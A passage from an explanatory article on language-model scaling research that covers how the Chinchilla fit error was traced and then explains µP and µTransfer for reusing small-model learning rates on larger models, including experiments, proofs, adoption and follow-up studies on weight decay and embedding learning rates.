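Fifteen papers omit how they counted parameters or compute, which explains much of the difference between Kaplan's result and Chinchilla's. Most of the papers that report the number of data points behind a fit used fewer than 50. Li and colleagues propose a checklist for future authors, which would make such omissions easier to spot. But a checklist would probably not have caught DeepMind's mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues described their curve fitting in enough detail for Epoch to follow it, but few authors would think to mention whether a program adds errors or averages them, since the best constants are the same either way. To find the mistake, a reader would have needed the code, or the losses to rerun the fit.

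Developers needed much less to follow Chinchilla's advice, only the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter or the example of Chinchilla itself. Meta released LLaMA more than a year before anyone traced the error in the fit. The delay did little harm to developers who copied the ratio, because the ratio was consistent with DeepMind's two sound methods and with Chinchilla itself. The error could mislead people who used the printed constants in their own calculations.

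Kaplan's case was more serious because the advice was wrong. DeepMind corrected it after two years, but it took more than four for anyone to explain the error. Compute was not the main obstacle, since all of Porian's experiments together used about 3 × 10²¹ operations, or 1 percent of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Porian's group also released its data, code and trained models, so its explanation is easier to check than either of the original papers was.

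The Chinchilla paper therefore gave outsiders enough detail to use its rule, but checking the rule required other information, which was available partly by luck. Epoch's researchers got the losses from a chart that happened to be in vector format, the full constants from comments that DeepMind had not deleted, and the cause of the discrepancy from an author willing to answer questions in public. DeepMind's original numbers remain hard to obtain. Frei works at Google DeepMind and Mlodozeniec was a student researcher there, yet their 2026 paper used the Chinchilla losses that Epoch had read off DeepMind's charts.

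## µP: tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a large one

Developers can use Chinchilla's rule to choose a model's size and the amount of text to train it on, but not its learning rate or other hyperparameters. When Porian and colleagues repeated Kaplan's experiment, they tuned these settings on small models and extrapolated the trend to larger ones. Researchers at Microsoft had already proposed a way to avoid extrapolating, called maximal update parametrization, or µP. It adjusts a network's initial weights and learning rates according to its width, so that the best learning rate setting stays about the same as the width changes. A developer can then tune a small model and use its settings unchanged on a large one, a procedure known as µTransfer.

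### A best learning rate that moves

A network's width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. Under the standard parametrization, a layer with n inputs starts with random weights of variance 1/n, and every layer uses the same learning rate. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the best learning rate for small transformers of three widths.

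| Width | Best learning rate, standard parametrization | Best learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.0003 | 1.0 |

The µP rates look large because µP divides them by the width before applying them to the hidden layers (those between input and output). A rate of 1.0 therefore means 0.0039 at width 256 and 0.00098 at width 1,024. Seo and colleagues tried rates about a factor of three apart, so they could have missed a small shift in the best rate under µP. Under the standard parametrization, however, the best rate fell tenfold while the width grew fourfold.

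*Tensor Programs V* (2022), which introduced µTransfer, contains an earlier demonstration with simple image classifiers. Under the standard parametrization, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. The smallest network's best rate gave very poor results on the largest one or made training diverge, meaning that the loss grew out of control. Tuning a small model under the standard parametrization can therefore mislead a developer into confidently choosing the wrong rate for a large one.

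### Why a wider layer needs smaller steps

Each value that a layer produces is a weighted sum of its n inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose each input has a size of about 1. The initial weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n, so each term also has a typical size of 1/√n. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, which makes the sum only about √n times as large as a single term. Its size is therefore about √n × 1/√n = 1 at any width.

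The changes made by training do not cancel in this way. Most developers of language models use Adam, an algorithm that divides the recent average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size. Each weight therefore moves by about the learning rate, η, at every step, whether its gradient is large or small. The direction of the move depends on the input that the weight multiplies, because the gradient for w₁ is x₁ times an error signal that all the weights in the sum share. When the layer next receives similar inputs, the n small changes all push the sum the same way:

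change in the sum ≈ n × η

With a learning rate of 0.0016, the change at width 256 is about 256 × 0.0016, or 0.41, in a sum whose size is about 1. At width 4,096, the same rate gives a change of 6.6, much larger than the original sum. To bring the change back to 0.41, the developer must lower the rate to 0.0001, a sixteenth of what it was. The hidden-layer learning rate must therefore be inversely proportional to width. Real changes align only partly, which makes the changes in the sum smaller but leaves the scaling the same as long as the degree of alignment doesn't depend on width.

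Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would make the input layer learn too slowly. In a language model, this layer is a table with one vector per token. The model looks up one vector at a time instead of summing over n inputs, so each number in the vector moves by about η at any width. If the developer lowers the shared rate sixteenfold, the wide model hardly learns its token vectors. This explains why, in *Tensor Programs V*, a transformer of width 8,192 did worse under the standard parametrization than under µP, even when each had its own best learning rate.

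### Rules for three kinds of layer

µP therefore treats the layers differently. The table shows how each setting scales with the width n when the developer uses Adam.

| Layer | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, µP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and all biases | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Hidden weights | 1/n | 1/n | fixed | 1/n |
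| Output weights | 1/n | 1/n² | fixed | 1/n |

The output weights, which produce the score for each token, need smaller starting values because training lines up the hidden values with them. This happens because the error signal passes back through the output weights to reach the hidden layers. The products of the hidden values and output weights then add up in proportion to n instead of √n. To keep the scores the same size as n grows, each output weight must be about 1/n, which means a variance of 1/n².

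A developer chooses a base width at which µP and the standard parametrization are identical, then scales the settings using the ratio of the new width to the base width. For a base width of 256 and a new width of 4,096, the ratio is 16.

| Setting | Width 256 | Width 4,096, standard | Width 4,096, µP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, input | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Learning rate, hidden | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |
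| Learning rate, output | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |
| Typical initial weight, hidden | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Typical initial weight, output | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0039 |

The developer tunes only the number 0.0016, and the rules supply the others.

Transformers need one more change. To decide how strongly one token should influence another, an attention layer multiplies two vectors of length d and adds up the products. Transformers usually divide this sum by √d, which suits random vectors. During training the two vectors become correlated and the sum grows in proportion to d, so µP divides by d instead. This matters only if d changes between the small and large models. The GPT-3 models, for example, keep d fixed and grow wider by adding attention units.

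Other training algorithms need different rules. With plain gradient descent, the learning rate stays fixed for hidden layers, falls as 1/n for the output layer and rises in proportion to n for the input layer. The choice of algorithm may also explain why OpenAI had to lower the learning rate as its GPT-3 models grew, while Google could use the same hyperparameters for all its T5 models, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with Adam, whereas Google trained T5 with Adafactor, which scales each update to the size of the weights. *Tensor Programs V* suggests that this comes closer to the correct scaling than Adam does.

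The paper is inconsistent about the input layer's Adam learning rate. One appendix passage increases it in proportion to width, while the tables and a worked example for transformers keep it fixed. The fixed rate agrees with the derivation, since Adam changes each input weight by about η per step at any width. A developer who followed the appendix passage when going from width 256 to 4,096 would set the rate 16 times too high.

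### From infinitely wide networks to a tuning method

µP began as pure theory. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied networks whose width grows without limit, which are easier to analyze than real ones. Both worked at Microsoft. The leading theory of such networks at the time, the neural tangent kernel, implied that their internal features barely change during training. Real networks owe much of their success to learning features, such as vectors that place related words close together. When Yang and Hu calculated word vectors for American cities and states under the older theory, the result was essentially random. Under µP, the cities and states separated into two groups.

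Yang and Hu studied rules that scale a network's initial weights, learning rate and fixed multipliers by powers of its width, n. They proved that if a network trains stably and learns anything under such a rule, then in the infinite-width limit either its features change during training or it behaves as the older theory describes. Under the standard parametrization, training is stable only if the learning rate falls as 1/n, and the features then no longer change in the limit. µP lets every layer change as much as it can without making training unstable, hence the name "maximal update."

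This theory covered plain gradient descent. *Tensor Programs V*, the fifth paper in Yang's series on wide networks, derived the rules for Adam and proposed µTransfer. It appeared in the NeurIPS 2021 proceedings, and a version was posted online in March 2022, the same month as Chinchilla. Its ten authors, as listed in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), were Yang, Hu, Babuschkin, Sidor, Liu, Farhi, Ryder, Pachocki, Chen and Gao. They came from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the partnership gave them access to OpenAI's GPT-3 code and training data. Ryder had also co-written the GPT-3 paper.

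The group's argument for µTransfer relies on the limit that Yang and Hu had found. As a µP network gets wider, its behavior approaches this limit, so the curve of loss against learning rate should converge to a fixed shape with a fixed lowest point. Under the standard parametrization with a fixed learning rate, the network has no stable limit, and the lowest point keeps moving as the network widens.

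The group acknowledged a gap in this argument. If a small network behaved like an infinitely wide one, its loss would also match, and nobody would need the large network. For µTransfer to be useful, the best learning rate has to stop changing at a modest width, while the loss keeps improving at much larger widths. Experiments showed that this happens, but the group could not explain why.

### Experiments up to 6.7 billion parameters

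The group tested µTransfer on two translation tasks, on BERT (a Google language model from 2018) and on a version of GPT-3. In each case, they tuned only the small model and compared the large one with a baseline that used published or default settings.

| Task | Small model | Large model | Measure | µTransfer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 4 million | 40 million | BLEU (higher is better) | 35.33 | 35.40 |
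| English to German | 15 million | 211 million | BLEU | 26.34 | 26.40 |
| BERT-large | 13 million | 350 million | Loss | 1.683 | 1.731 |
| GPT-3 | 40 million | 6.7 billion | Loss | 1.98 | 2.03 |

BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with human translations. The figures for µTransfer are medians over repeated searches. The group also copied settings from the small model to the large one under the standard parametrization, on the translation tasks and BERT, and training diverged every time.

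The German-to-English task gives the cleanest comparison with ordinary tuning, because the group gave both methods the same compute and repeated each search 25 times. That compute was enough for 64 trials on the small model or five on the large one. The median scores were close, at 35.33 for µTransfer and 35.00 for direct tuning. The main benefit of µTransfer here was a lower risk of a bad result. A quarter of the direct searches ended at 33.62 or below, while a quarter of the µTransfer searches ended at 35.27 or below.

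The BERT experiments showed that one search could find settings for several models. The group tried 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter model and used the best one for both BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, and BERT-large. The whole search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

For the GPT-3 test, the small model had a width of 256 and the large one a width of 4,096. The group ran 467 random trials on the small model, 350 of them on 4 billion tokens and 117 on 16 billion. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the cost works out as follows:

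- search: 40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰
- final run: 6.7 billion × 300 billion ≈ 2.0 × 10²¹

The ratio is 6.5 percent, which the group rounded to 7. It falls as the large model grows, because the small model can stay the same size. For the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the same search would have added about 0.25 percent, although the group did not test transfer at that size.

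The tuned model did better than the 6.7-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 paper on most tests and roughly matched the 13-billion-parameter one. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 72.0 percent without examples, compared with 67.4 for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and 70.9 for the 13-billion-parameter one. It did worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on some tests, including LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, where it scored 74.7 percent with several examples, compared with 79.1 for the GPT-3 model.

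However, µTransfer may not account for all of the improvement, because the two models differed in other ways. The group retrained the original model as a baseline but mistakenly gave it an older method of encoding token positions than the tuned model had. The tuned model's learning rate also followed a different schedule. The tuned model kept diverging at first because some values were too small for the 16-bit numbers used in the calculation, so the group switched it to 32-bit numbers. The baseline stayed at 16 bits because the group lacked the computing resources to rerun it.

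The 7 percent figure also excludes those failed full-size attempts. The experiment is good evidence that settings from a model 168 times smaller can work well, but only weak evidence of how much they improved the result. Nobody tuned the large model directly, so the experiment can't show how close the settings were to the best ones.

µTransfer can also work in reverse. In a separate project, a model with 6 billion parameters under the standard parametrization repeatedly became unstable in the middle of training. The group translated its hyperparameters to a model with 100 million parameters, which became unstable too, and found better settings by a random search on the small model. A developer can use this method to study a large-scale failure without paying for more large runs.

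### What does not transfer

The mathematical argument applies only to width. *Tensor Programs V* lists several settings and changes that fall outside it or that transferred poorly in experiments:

- Regularization, which keeps a model from memorizing its training data, does not transfer well. It includes dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and weight decay, which later caused trouble in real training runs. The right amount depends on how much data the developer has, and µP takes no account of that.
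- Transfer from a shallow network to a deep one is less reliable. The best size for the initial weights changed with depth. For an older transformer design, which normalizes values after each block instead of before it, transfer across depth generally failed.
- Transfer to a new batch size, text length or training time has only experimental support. It generally worked for transformers above certain minimums, such as a width of 256, a batch of 32 sequences and 5,000 training steps.
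- Settings may not carry over to a different dataset or task.

µP's limitation with regularization settings matters most when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small dataset. In the BERT experiment, the group chose the fine-tuning settings by hand. The method suits pretraining on a huge body of text better because the model sees little of its data more than once and has less opportunity to memorize it.

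The depth restriction matters more for language models, since developers usually make them both wider and deeper. The GPT-3 experiment avoided the problem by using the same number of layers in the small and large models. The BERT experiment did change the depth, starting from a small model with 10 layers, and worked well because the group fixed the size of the initial weights and tuned the other settings.

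### A proof for linear networks

The group had argued that µP's limit guarantees transfer across width. Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, points out that the supporting arguments were heuristic and gives what he describes as the first rigorous proof. The proof covers linear networks of any depth, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another and lack the nonlinear steps that let real networks learn complicated patterns. Hayou also assumes plain gradient descent and a squared-error loss. He trains only the hidden layers but notes that the results extend to the others.

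The argument is simplest for a single training step, which subtracts η times a gradient from each of the L hidden matrices. Multiplying the updated matrices gives an output that is a polynomial in η, with terms up to η^L. Under µP, as the width n grows, the coefficient of η^k shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(k−1)/2) for every k above 1. Going from width 256 to 4,096 reduces the bound on the η² term by a factor of 4 and the bound on the η³ term by a factor of 16. In the infinite-width limit, only the term in η remains, so the loss is a parabola in η whose lowest point does not depend on the width.

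Hayou also gives a formula for that lowest point. With one training example whose inputs have an average squared size of 1, the best learning rate is 1/L, where L is the number of hidden layers, so a network with ten hidden layers should use 0.1 at any large width. The difference between the best rate at width n and this limit shrinks as 1/√n. Hayou then extends the result to later training steps, where the best rate again settles at a constant above zero as width grows, whereas under the standard parametrization it falls toward zero.

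The proof supports transfer only across width. In the one-step formula, doubling the number of hidden layers halves the best learning rate, so a rate tuned on a shallow linear network would be too high for a deep one. The proof also doesn't cover Adam or the transformer's nonlinear layers. According to Seo and colleagues, Yang and Littwin's *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the general theory of µP to Adam. But the evidence that the best learning rate transfers in the networks developers train still comes from experiments.

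### A software package and the work it leaves

Microsoft released µP as mup, a free Python package for PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. Developers can install it with one command. They supply a model at the base width and the model they want to train. The package compares the two to find which dimensions grow, then scales the initial weights and learning rates. A model at the base width behaves exactly as it did before the developer adopted mup, so existing experiments remain valid.

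The paper also records the kind of practical advice that laboratories often pass on only by word of mouth. It recommends setting the output weights to zero at the start, because random initial weights affect a small model's early training more than a large one's. It also advises against shrinking the vectors in the attention layers too far when scaling down the model, because very short vectors make the results of the hyperparameter search noisy. A length of 32 was generally enough.

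The inventors of µP left little of the method unwritten. Anyone could get the rules, a worked example for transformers and working code in a PyTorch package without contacting Microsoft or OpenAI. But developers still had to convert their existing code, and *Tensor Programs V* warns that this is error-prone because common software assumes the standard parametrization. They had to replace the output layer, change the attention formula and use the package's versions of the training algorithms. Teams that didn't use PyTorch had to write these parts themselves.

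The group proposed a test called the coordinate check to catch mistakes in the code. The developer trains networks of several widths for a few steps and measures the average size of the values in every layer. If the sizes grow or shrink steadily with width, the code probably contains an error. The test takes little compute and requires no knowledge of the theory, so it partly makes up for a newcomer's lack of experience.

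But the coordinate check can be misleading for newer designs. Seo and colleagues studied hybrids that combine transformer blocks with state-space blocks, which process text by updating a running summary of it. Every parametrization they tried failed the check on these models, yet the original µP rules still kept the best learning rate the same from width 256 to 2,048. Rules derived specifically for state-space blocks did worse, perhaps because the derivation assumed conditions that differ from ordinary practice. A developer with a new design therefore has to test transfer directly by finding the best learning rate at several widths.

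Each new hyperparameter may also need its own scaling rule. In *σTransfer*, Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026) wanted to reuse a setting that controls how uncertain a network's predictions are. Training under µP was not enough to keep the setting's best value stable, so they derived an additional rule.

Once the code works, the adopter must still run the search on the small model, choosing the model's size, the hyperparameters to tune and the range to try for each. In the GPT-3 experiment, 101 of the 467 trials diverged, even though µP's inventors helped design the search. The search found a learning rate of 0.006 and suggested that most of the other settings mattered little. Another developer cannot safely copy that learning rate, because it was tuned for OpenAI's data and model design, but can repeat the search with similarly little compute.

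Outsiders could not repeat the GPT-3 experiment, because OpenAI kept the code and training data private. They could check the method only by trying it on their own models.

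## Tests of µP in real training runs

Cerebras published an early outside trial of µP in April 2023, thirteen months after *Tensor Programs V* appeared online. Dey and colleagues trained all seven Cerebras-GPT models under the standard parametrization. They also trained µP versions of the five smallest, which have 111 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

### Cerebras-GPT with and without µP

For the µP versions, the group tuned the hyperparameters on a model with 40 million parameters and used the resulting learning rate, 0.006, at every size. For the standard versions, it lowered the rate in steps, from 0.0006 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the two largest.

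| Parameters | Loss, standard | Loss, µP | Average accuracy on seven tests, standard | Average accuracy, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 2.608 | 2.588 | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| 256 million | 2.349 | 2.359 | 34.7% | 35.1% |
| 590 million | 2.181 | 2.155 | 37.0% | 37.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.997 | 1.984 | 41.0% | 41.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.834 | 1.846 | 46.2% | 46.1% |

µP gave a lower loss at three of the five sizes and a higher one at the other two, including the largest. On average, its loss was 0.3 percent lower. Training the same model again with a different random seed typically changes the loss by about 0.35 percent, so over five pairs of models, chance alone would often produce an average difference of 0.2 percent. The improvement in loss is therefore weak evidence for µP.

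The comparison also favored µP in two ways. According to Cerebras' *Train an LLM using Maximal Update Parameterization*, the company ran a search for µP's hyperparameters but took the standard models' hyperparameters from the best results in the literature. The two largest µP models also used a different learning-rate schedule, which the group had found tended to work better. On the other hand, Dey and colleagues thought they had been lucky with the settings for the standard 2.7-billion-parameter model.

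The group saw a larger benefit in predictability. The standard models' losses scattered around their fitted scaling law with a standard deviation of 0.66 percent, compared with 0.04 percent for the µP models. Less scatter would help developers forecast the loss of larger models. But 0.04 percent is far below the usual variation between random seeds, so repeating the experiment would probably show more scatter for the µP models.

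Cerebras applied Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to every model in the family but used µP for only some of them. It trained the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models only under the standard parametrization. Both methods had been online since March 2022.

### Who else used µP

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than µP for Learning Rate Transfer*, name most of the models in the table below as later uses of µP, and Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, add BTLM-3B-8K and Jais.

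| Model | Year | Evidence of µP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | Its technical report includes *Tensor Programs V* in the references |
| BTLM-3B-8K and Jais | 2023 | Bergsma and colleagues list both as users |
| MiniCPM (Tsinghua University) | 2024 | Its developers used µP to set the learning rate |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | 2024 | Its configuration files suggest µP |
| Command A (Cohere) | 2025 | Kosson and colleagues list it as using a variant |
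| Falcon-H1 | 2025 | Kosson and colleagues list it as using a variant |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | Meta used an internal technique called MetaP |

The evidence is weakest for the best-known models. OpenAI employees co-wrote *Tensor Programs V*, so the company knew about µP, but a reference to the paper doesn't show that it used the method for GPT-4. The code released with xAI's earlier model, Grok-1, also contains fixed multipliers like those in µP models, but that code is for running the finished model and doesn't show how xAI set the learning rates. Kosson and colleagues think Meta's MetaP probably scales the learning rate in a similar way to µP, but they count Llama 4 among the models whose training details are unknown.

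Seo and colleagues explain that the Falcon-H1 team, a documented user of µP, tuned 35 multipliers for different parts of its network, in models of up to 34 billion parameters. The team's stated aims were stable training and better performance, and it did not set out to transfer a learning rate from small models to large ones.

A developer missing from the table may still use µP, because many companies publish little about how they train their models. The table therefore shows that µP reached several countries within three years, but not what share of developers use it.

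### Slower than Chinchilla

Cerebras researchers co-wrote the reports on both BTLM-3B-8K and Jais, so most of the openly documented users of µP in 2023 had a connection to one company. In September 2024, Cerebras' *The Practitioner's Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization* still described adoption as limited and attributed this to the complexity of the mathematics and the difficulty of implementation. Microsoft had released its software package two and a half years earlier. Within the same length of time after Chinchilla's publication, Meta had released three generations of Llama models.

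Using µP takes more software work than using Chinchilla's ratio, and several groups tried to make it easier. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, worked with Cerebras to add µP to nanoGPT, a popular, compact program for training language models. The German company Aleph Alpha announced in *In awe at the scale of these tensors* that it had added u-µP, a variant it developed with the chip company Graphcore, to its main training code. This variant also keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, so that most of the large matrix multiplications can use 8-bit numbers.

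Developers also had less to gain from µP than *Tensor Programs V* implied, because many were already lowering the learning rate as their models got wider. Bergsma and colleagues cite the Cerebras guide for the observation that learning rates in the GPT, Llama and DeepMind model families fall roughly in proportion to one over the width, just as µP prescribes for hidden layers. The standard Cerebras-GPT models follow the same pattern:

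| Parameters | Width | Learning rate | Width × learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 768 | 0.0006 | 0.46 |
| 590 million | 1,536 | 0.0002 | 0.31 |
| 2.7 billion | 2,560 | 0.0002 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 5,120 | 0.00012 | 0.61 |

If the rule held exactly, the last column would be constant. It varies by a factor of two while the width grows almost sevenfold, so developers had evidently found much of µP's main rule by trial and error, or copied it from others who had. A team that already had workable learning rates would have had less reason to rewrite its training code for µP.

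### Why weight decay matters

µP's theory relies on two assumptions about a hidden layer. The weights should stay nearly random relative to the layer's inputs, while the updates to the weights should line up with those inputs.

Kosson and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, measured both kinds of alignment while training Llama-style models. µP's assumptions held at the start of training but soon failed. The theory implies that an update of a given relative size has four times the effect in a model 16 times as wide. After the early phase of training, the effect was about the same at every width.

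The cause they propose is the batch size. Each weight update combines the gradients from all the tokens in a batch. When the layer next sees one of those tokens, the part of the update that came from that token lines up perfectly with the input. In a layer of width n, the part from any other token is weaker by a factor of about √n, because the two inputs point in unrelated directions. But a batch of B tokens has B − 1 such parts, and together they grow to about √B times the size of one. The combined effect of the other tokens is therefore larger than the token's own by a factor of about

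√B × 1/√n = √(B/n)

Kosson and colleagues used batches of 1,048,576 tokens, so at a width of 2,048 the factor is about 23. µP's theory assumes that the width is much larger than the batch size, but in normal practice the batch size is much larger than the width. The calculation treats the gradients of different tokens as unrelated. Early in training they are strongly related, which explains why µP's assumptions hold at first.

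Learning rates nevertheless transfer well under µP, and Kosson and colleagues attribute this to weight decay. Most developers train with AdamW, which in its common form multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. This shrinkage eventually balances the growth caused by the updates. From then on, the size of an update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ).

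When µP lowers the learning rate for a wider model, the developer can leave λ alone or raise it to keep ηλ constant, which researchers call independent weight decay. For a model 16 times wider than the base model, the choice works out as follows:

| | Width 256 | Width 4,096, λ unchanged | Width 4,096, λ raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.0016 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
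| Product ηλ | 0.00016 | 0.00001 | 0.00016 |
| Relative size of late updates | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

µP's theory calls for the smaller updates in the middle column. In the experiments, which trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well only when the group raised λ. Several earlier studies had also found that µP needs independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues point out that this setting eventually cancels the scaling that µP was designed to provide.

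µP still makes updates smaller at the beginning, by a factor of 16 in this example, and the difference then fades. This works like a longer warmup. To test this explanation, the group removed µP's scaling and changed the warmup instead. An ordinary linear warmup gave poor transfer, even when it lasted for half of training. Adding a second warmup that grew exponentially could give good transfer, although it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates.

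Kosson and colleagues still consider µP with independent weight decay a "perfectly valid and practical" method. They tested a simplified version that omits µP's treatment of the output layer and attention, because earlier experiments had found that adjusting each layer's learning rate worked at least as well. Their criticism therefore applies to µP's rule for the hidden learning rate, and to the explanation for that rule more than its results.

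### A fitted rule for weight decay

Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras had already published a way to choose λ. They used µP for the learning rate and trained about 400 models, most with between 111 million and 1.7 billion parameters, to find a rule for weight decay. Their rule uses the quantity

τ = B/(ηλD)

where B is the batch size in tokens and D is the number of training tokens. τ is roughly the fraction of the training run whose updates still count in the final weights. Its best value fell as the number of tokens per parameter rose:

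τ = 1.084 × (D/N)^−0.527

A developer can calculate τ from this formula and then solve for λ. One of the group's models had 610 million parameters, a width of 2,048 and 12.1 billion training tokens, or about 20 per parameter. The calculation for it is

- learning rate: 0.0162 (tuned at width 256) × 256/2,048 ≈ 0.0020
- τ: 1.084 × 20^−0.527 ≈ 0.22
- λ for a batch of 516,000 tokens: 516,000 / (0.0020 × 12.1 billion × 0.22) ≈ 0.09
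- λ for a batch four times larger: ≈ 0.38

The value of λ for the smaller batch is almost the same as 0.1, the default that many developers have used since GPT-3. The group found no improvement over the default when it tuned λ at that batch size, but tuning λ with the larger batch lowered the loss from 2.599 to 2.592. The default therefore does not suit every batch size.

The formula made good predictions for runs with 1,000 times the compute of the smallest ones. When the group changed the batch size, adjusting λ gave a lower loss than adjusting the learning rate at six of the eight sizes tested. The same experiments showed that the best batch size grows roughly as D^0.4 and does not depend on the number of parameters.

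Rearranging the definition of τ gives ηλ = B/(Dτ), which does not contain the width. When µP lowers η for a wider model with the same batch size, tokens and parameters, λ must rise by the same factor to satisfy the formula. Bergsma and colleagues therefore arrived at independent weight decay by fitting a curve, some months before Kosson and colleagues explained why µP needs it.

Bergsma and colleagues also found that choosing the learning rate doesn't require µP's theory. Porian and colleagues had fitted a rule to experiments in which the best learning rate falls as N^(−1/3), where N is the number of parameters. If the ratio of width to depth is constant, N grows with the cube of the width, so the learning rate falls as one over the width, as it does in µP. Bergsma and colleagues prefer µP because it also works when the ratio changes, but they say that either rule can supply the learning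 rate.

### One layer's learning rate

A third account of µP's success came in May 2026. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, started from a standard parametrization in which one learning rate for the whole network falls in proportion to the width. This resembles what developers were already doing. µP differs from it in four ways:

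- the embedding layer, which holds a vector for each token, keeps a fixed learning rate
- the normalization layers also keep a fixed learning rate
- the output weights start smaller
- attention divides by the length of its vectors instead of the square root

Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of these changes at widths from 128 to 2,048. They trained each model for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. For each combination, they fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the width and learning rate. They measured the formula's error, whether a poorly chosen learning rate raised the loss more in wider models, and how low the loss would eventually fall.

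The standard parametrization did nearly as well as µP on two of the three measures, but its prediction error was about three times as large because training was often unstable. Giving the embedding layer a fixed learning rate removed the instability and let the standard parametrization match µP on all three measures. Lowering the embedding layer's learning rate in a µP model brought the instability back.

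How fast the embedding layer trained early in a run also mattered. When the researchers slowed its training early in a µP run, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and later layers did not make up for the poorly trained embedding vectors. Speeding up its training early in a standard run removed the instability.

This result supports the part of µP's original argument about token vectors, which need not learn more slowly in a wider network. That rule can be derived without the alignment assumptions that Kosson and colleagues found to fail. A developer who already lowers the learning rate with width may therefore get most of µP's benefit by changing one setting.

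The experiments used one dataset, one random seed per configuration and models of at most about a billion parameters. Some results are hard to interpret. Kalra and Barkeshli kept the attention vectors at a length of 64, so the two attention rules differed by the same factor of eight at every width. Yet adding µP's attention rule to the standard parametrization made transfer less reliable, and so did removing it from µP. The changes may interact, as the researchers warn, or some of the differences may be noise.

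Kalra and Barkeshli also disagree with Kosson and colleagues about weight decay. In their study, the most stable set-ups transferred learning rates without weight decay, and adding it did not fix the least stable ones. The disagreement is partly because Kosson and colleagues compared ways of changing λ as models get wider, while Kalra and Barkeshli kept ηλ constant across widths and varied its strength. The study's results therefore don't contradict the finding that leaving λ unchanged under µP gives poor transfer, but they do make it less likely that weight decay is essential to every kind of transfer.

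### Depth, experts and hybrids

Bergsma and colleagues cite CompleteP, a 2025 method that Cerebras researchers helped develop, for transferring settings to deeper models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a different rule in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, in which the best learning rate is proportional to the depth to the power −3/2. Under this rule, a developer who doubles the depth should divide the learning rate by about 2.8. They derived it for a single step of plain gradient descent at the start of training.

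Seo and colleagues got a different result with AdamW. They trained eight designs, including transformers and hybrids with state-space blocks, at depths from 4 to 32 layers, and the same learning rate was best every time. Under the −3/2 rule, the best rate would have fallen by a factor of about 23, which their tests would easily have detected. The two studies used different training methods and initial weights, so both may be right for their own set-ups, but a developer can't safely apply a depth rule from one set-up to the other.

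Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, can also vary in the number and size of their experts. Wu and colleagues cite 2026 research that uses special parametrizations to vary these together with width and depth.

µP's theory does not cover hybrids, but its ordinary rules worked even on Nemotron-H, a hybrid design from Nvidia, with no measurable loss from reusing the small model's learning rate. According to Seo and colleagues, developers of commercial hybrids generally still tune their settings again at each size. These developers may not know that µP works on hybrids, or they may not trust it without a theoretical guarantee.

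### Does an adopter need the theory?

The experiments support µP's rules more strongly than they support the original explanation for them. Wider models need lower learning rates in their hidden layers, and embedding layers need higher ones. But the alignment that should make the hidden-layer rule necessary disappears early in training, and µP also works on hybrids even though its creators' theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

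Developers don't need µP's theory to train an ordinary transformer. Many had roughly the right learning rates before they had heard of µP, and those who fitted a curve to experiments arrived at the same rule. The theory could also mislead developers about weight decay. Following µP's rules and leaving the weight decay λ unchanged would have been consistent with the theory but would have given poor transfer on a long run. Researchers had to find out by experiment that λ should be raised as µP lowers the learning rate η.

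Some hyperparameters also have to be tuned again. In 2023, Cerebras found that a learning rate of 0.006 worked best for its 40-million-parameter model. In 2025, it found that 0.0162 worked best for a 39-million-parameter model with a newer design and different training text. The later search took 350 short trials and used about 3 percent of the compute for the largest model in *Power Lines*. A company that trains large models can easily repeat such a search, and can check transfer at two or three widths before relying on the result.

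## Fitted formulas for learning rate and batch size

µP does not supply a batch size, and its original theory takes no account of how long training lasts. Some developers therefore rely on measurement. They train many small models, find the best learning rate and batch size for each combination of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and fit a power law to the results.

### From a grid of runs to a formula

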